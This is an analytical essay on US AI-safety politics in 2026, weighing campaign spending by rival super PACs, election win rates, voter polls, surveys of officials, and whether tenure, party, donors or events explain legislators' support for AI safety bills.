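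Outside spending in the race was nearly equal. Safety groups outspent the industry by more than two to one, but Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had been a protégé of the retiring congressman and had the governor's endorsement. Bores's chance of winning in betting markets rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him better known, so his defeat is weak evidence that supporting AI safety loses votes.

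In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won their seats (59%). Leading the Future's candidates had won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two races still uncalled, when NDTV Profit reported the results. These win rates are weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats.

Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, and its money doesn't change those odds. It can expect about 43 wins out of 48, or 89%. Another group backs 7 candidates who each have a 95% chance and 10 who each have a 30% chance, which its money raises to 40%. It can expect about 11 wins out of 17, or 63%. The second group has the worse record, even though its money adds one seat on average and the first group's adds none.

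A strong year for one party distorts the figures further. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a national swing raises Democrats' chances in evenly matched seats from 50% to 70%, a group that backs ten of these Democrats can expect seven wins instead of five, even if it spends nothing. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) add in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections, so the November results mostly confirmed choices the groups had made in the primaries.

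A group also cannot be sure that the candidates it backs will support its position. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. It was also a major supporter of Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who has called for federal guardrails. But a group needs fewer allies to block legislation than to pass it, because either chamber can stop a bill and the president can veto it.

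Other legislators who supported safety laws went on to higher office. Wiener won a seat in the US House with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, who had written a sweeping AI law in Colorado. Both are Democrats and it was a strong year for their party, so their victories don't show that voters rewarded them for those laws.

### Which costs voters have in mind

In September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by AP and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

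The strongest results come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute report on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, so the consistent majority matters more than the exact figures.

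Most of these questions described duties for companies without mentioning a cost to respondents. A voter who wants an off switch may still object to higher taxes or a long wait for better medical software. The $310 billion a year that Charles Jones suggested as a minimum is roughly $2,300 per American household. Support would probably fall if a poll asked people to pay that much.

The election results are even harder to interpret, because voters also worry about jobs, children and electricity bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in one exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, respondents could have been thinking of a future AI catastrophe or of next year's electricity bill. Voters also passed more than 40 local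 measures to restrict data centers, but such measures don't necessarily make AI models safer.

In AI Policy Institute polling, 57% of respondents wanted a local ban on data centers when the only alternative was data centers without AI rules. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative included both safety rules and job protections such as retraining, so the survey can't show how much of the drop was due to the safety rules.

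Legislators have acted faster on more immediate problems. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the effect of data centers on electricity costs. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills on online harms to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 covered children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. By early December 2026, neither chamber had voted on the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals. The comparison isn't exact, because the electricity bill would also make building permits easier to get, which gave friends of the industry a reason to support it.

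Public concern about jobs and electricity bills may still help a safety law pass by making legislators less afraid of the AI industry. But voters who mainly want cheaper electricity could lose interest once they get it, and legislators would then have less reason to defend costly safety tests.

### Surveys of the people who decide

Surveys of officials give some idea of what they believe, but not of what they would give up for AI safety. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reports on two surveys of elected officials in counties, towns and cities, one with 524 respondents in 2022 and one with 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which cut the gap between the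 parties from 32 percentage points to 16.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the AI systems that current bills address. Most of the officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, and 52% did not feel informed enough to make them. They also gave up nothing by agreeing that the government should regulate AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people closer to national decisions, including former under secretaries, retired generals and some people still serving in government (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, supported the survey.

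The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents faced something close to a real trade-off. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and gave the level of risk they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the estimated chance was at or above the level they would accept. In addition, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050.

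Of the 42 who answered detailed questions on cybersecurity, 93% favored mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI. The Institute observes that this strong private support has led to few public calls for regulation. Officials may keep quiet because disagreeing with the administration could harm their careers. That would be a high k in the decision rule rather than a short time horizon. But the sample was small, the organizers chose whom to approach, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it.

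Neither survey included questions about how long respondents expected to stay in office, or whether they would accept losing a promotion or an election to prevent a catastrophe.

### How well tenure fits these decisions

Newsom appears to have become more willing to impose AI safety costs as his time as governor ran out. He vetoed SB 1047 with about 27 months left, signed SB 53 with 15 months left, and proposed shutdown powers and caps on self-improvement with less than two months left. He may have felt freer because he could not run for governor again, or he may have been preparing to run for president. AI had also become far more capable in the meantime. Any of these explanations fits his record better than the idea that having less time left made him care less about the future.

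The Trump administration changed its position even faster, although the end date of Trump's term stayed the same. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift among prominent officials after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking abilities. For months before that, they had dismissed concerns about the risks and tried to override state safety laws. The change was far from complete. On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), but he signed the accord later that month.

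Tenure does no better at explaining why politicians disagree at any one time. When the Senate voted on state AI laws in 2025, about a third of its members had 18 months left in their terms, a third had three and a half years, and a third had five and a half, yet 99 senators voted the same way. The exception, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had announced two days earlier that he would not run again. That fits the idea that retirement frees politicians from pressure from voters, but Tillis voted against state regulation.

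The two main sponsors of a proposed permanent ban on superintelligence have very different time horizons. Bernie Sanders is 85 and has four years left in his Senate term, while Greg Casar is in his thirties and must win a House election every two years. House members also wrote the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider stronger than the bill from Schiff, a senator with a six-year term. These few sponsors can't represent all of Congress, but they show that legislators don't need long terms to support costly safety rules.

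Party explains more of the difference in support for AI regulation. Most sponsors of the strictest federal proposals are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Democratic local officials and voters also support regulation more often than Republican ones. But party can't explain why Democratic governors rejected or weakened bills that Democratic legislators had passed. Party also isn't the same as ideology. Republicans disagree about blocking state laws because some want states to govern themselves and others want one light national rule.

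The powers that come with each office help explain the remaining differences. Obernolte and Trahan serve equal terms and agreed on many safety duties, but they disagreed about overriding state laws. Committees also protect their jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from them. A legislator who expects to spend thirty more years in Congress could still vote against such a panel for that reason.

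Pressure from donors is the hardest explanation to test. Public First supported Maloy, but she had already introduced AI legislation, so the money may have followed her position instead of causing it. Leading the Future may have had an effect that can't be measured, because nobody can count the safety bills that other legislators decided not to introduce because of Bores's defeat. The support that Donalds and McAdams gave to regulation shows only that campaign money doesn't always buy agreement.

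Changes in politicians' positions seem to follow events more closely than any of these fixed characteristics. Local officials' support for regulation rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, the White House changed course after a leap in AI hacking ability, and Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Events can change what politicians believe about the danger, but they also change what voters notice, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) offers some support for the idea that events changed politicians' beliefs. The senator writes that he had heard about the existential threat for years, and doubts that everyone in Congress had been listening.

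The timing of the costs may fit a theory of short electoral horizons better. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its rules would start in December 2028, a month after the next presidential and congressional elections. Legislators could claim credit for the law before companies had to pay for most of it. But officials would also need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the sponsors wanted emergency powers to begin almost at once.
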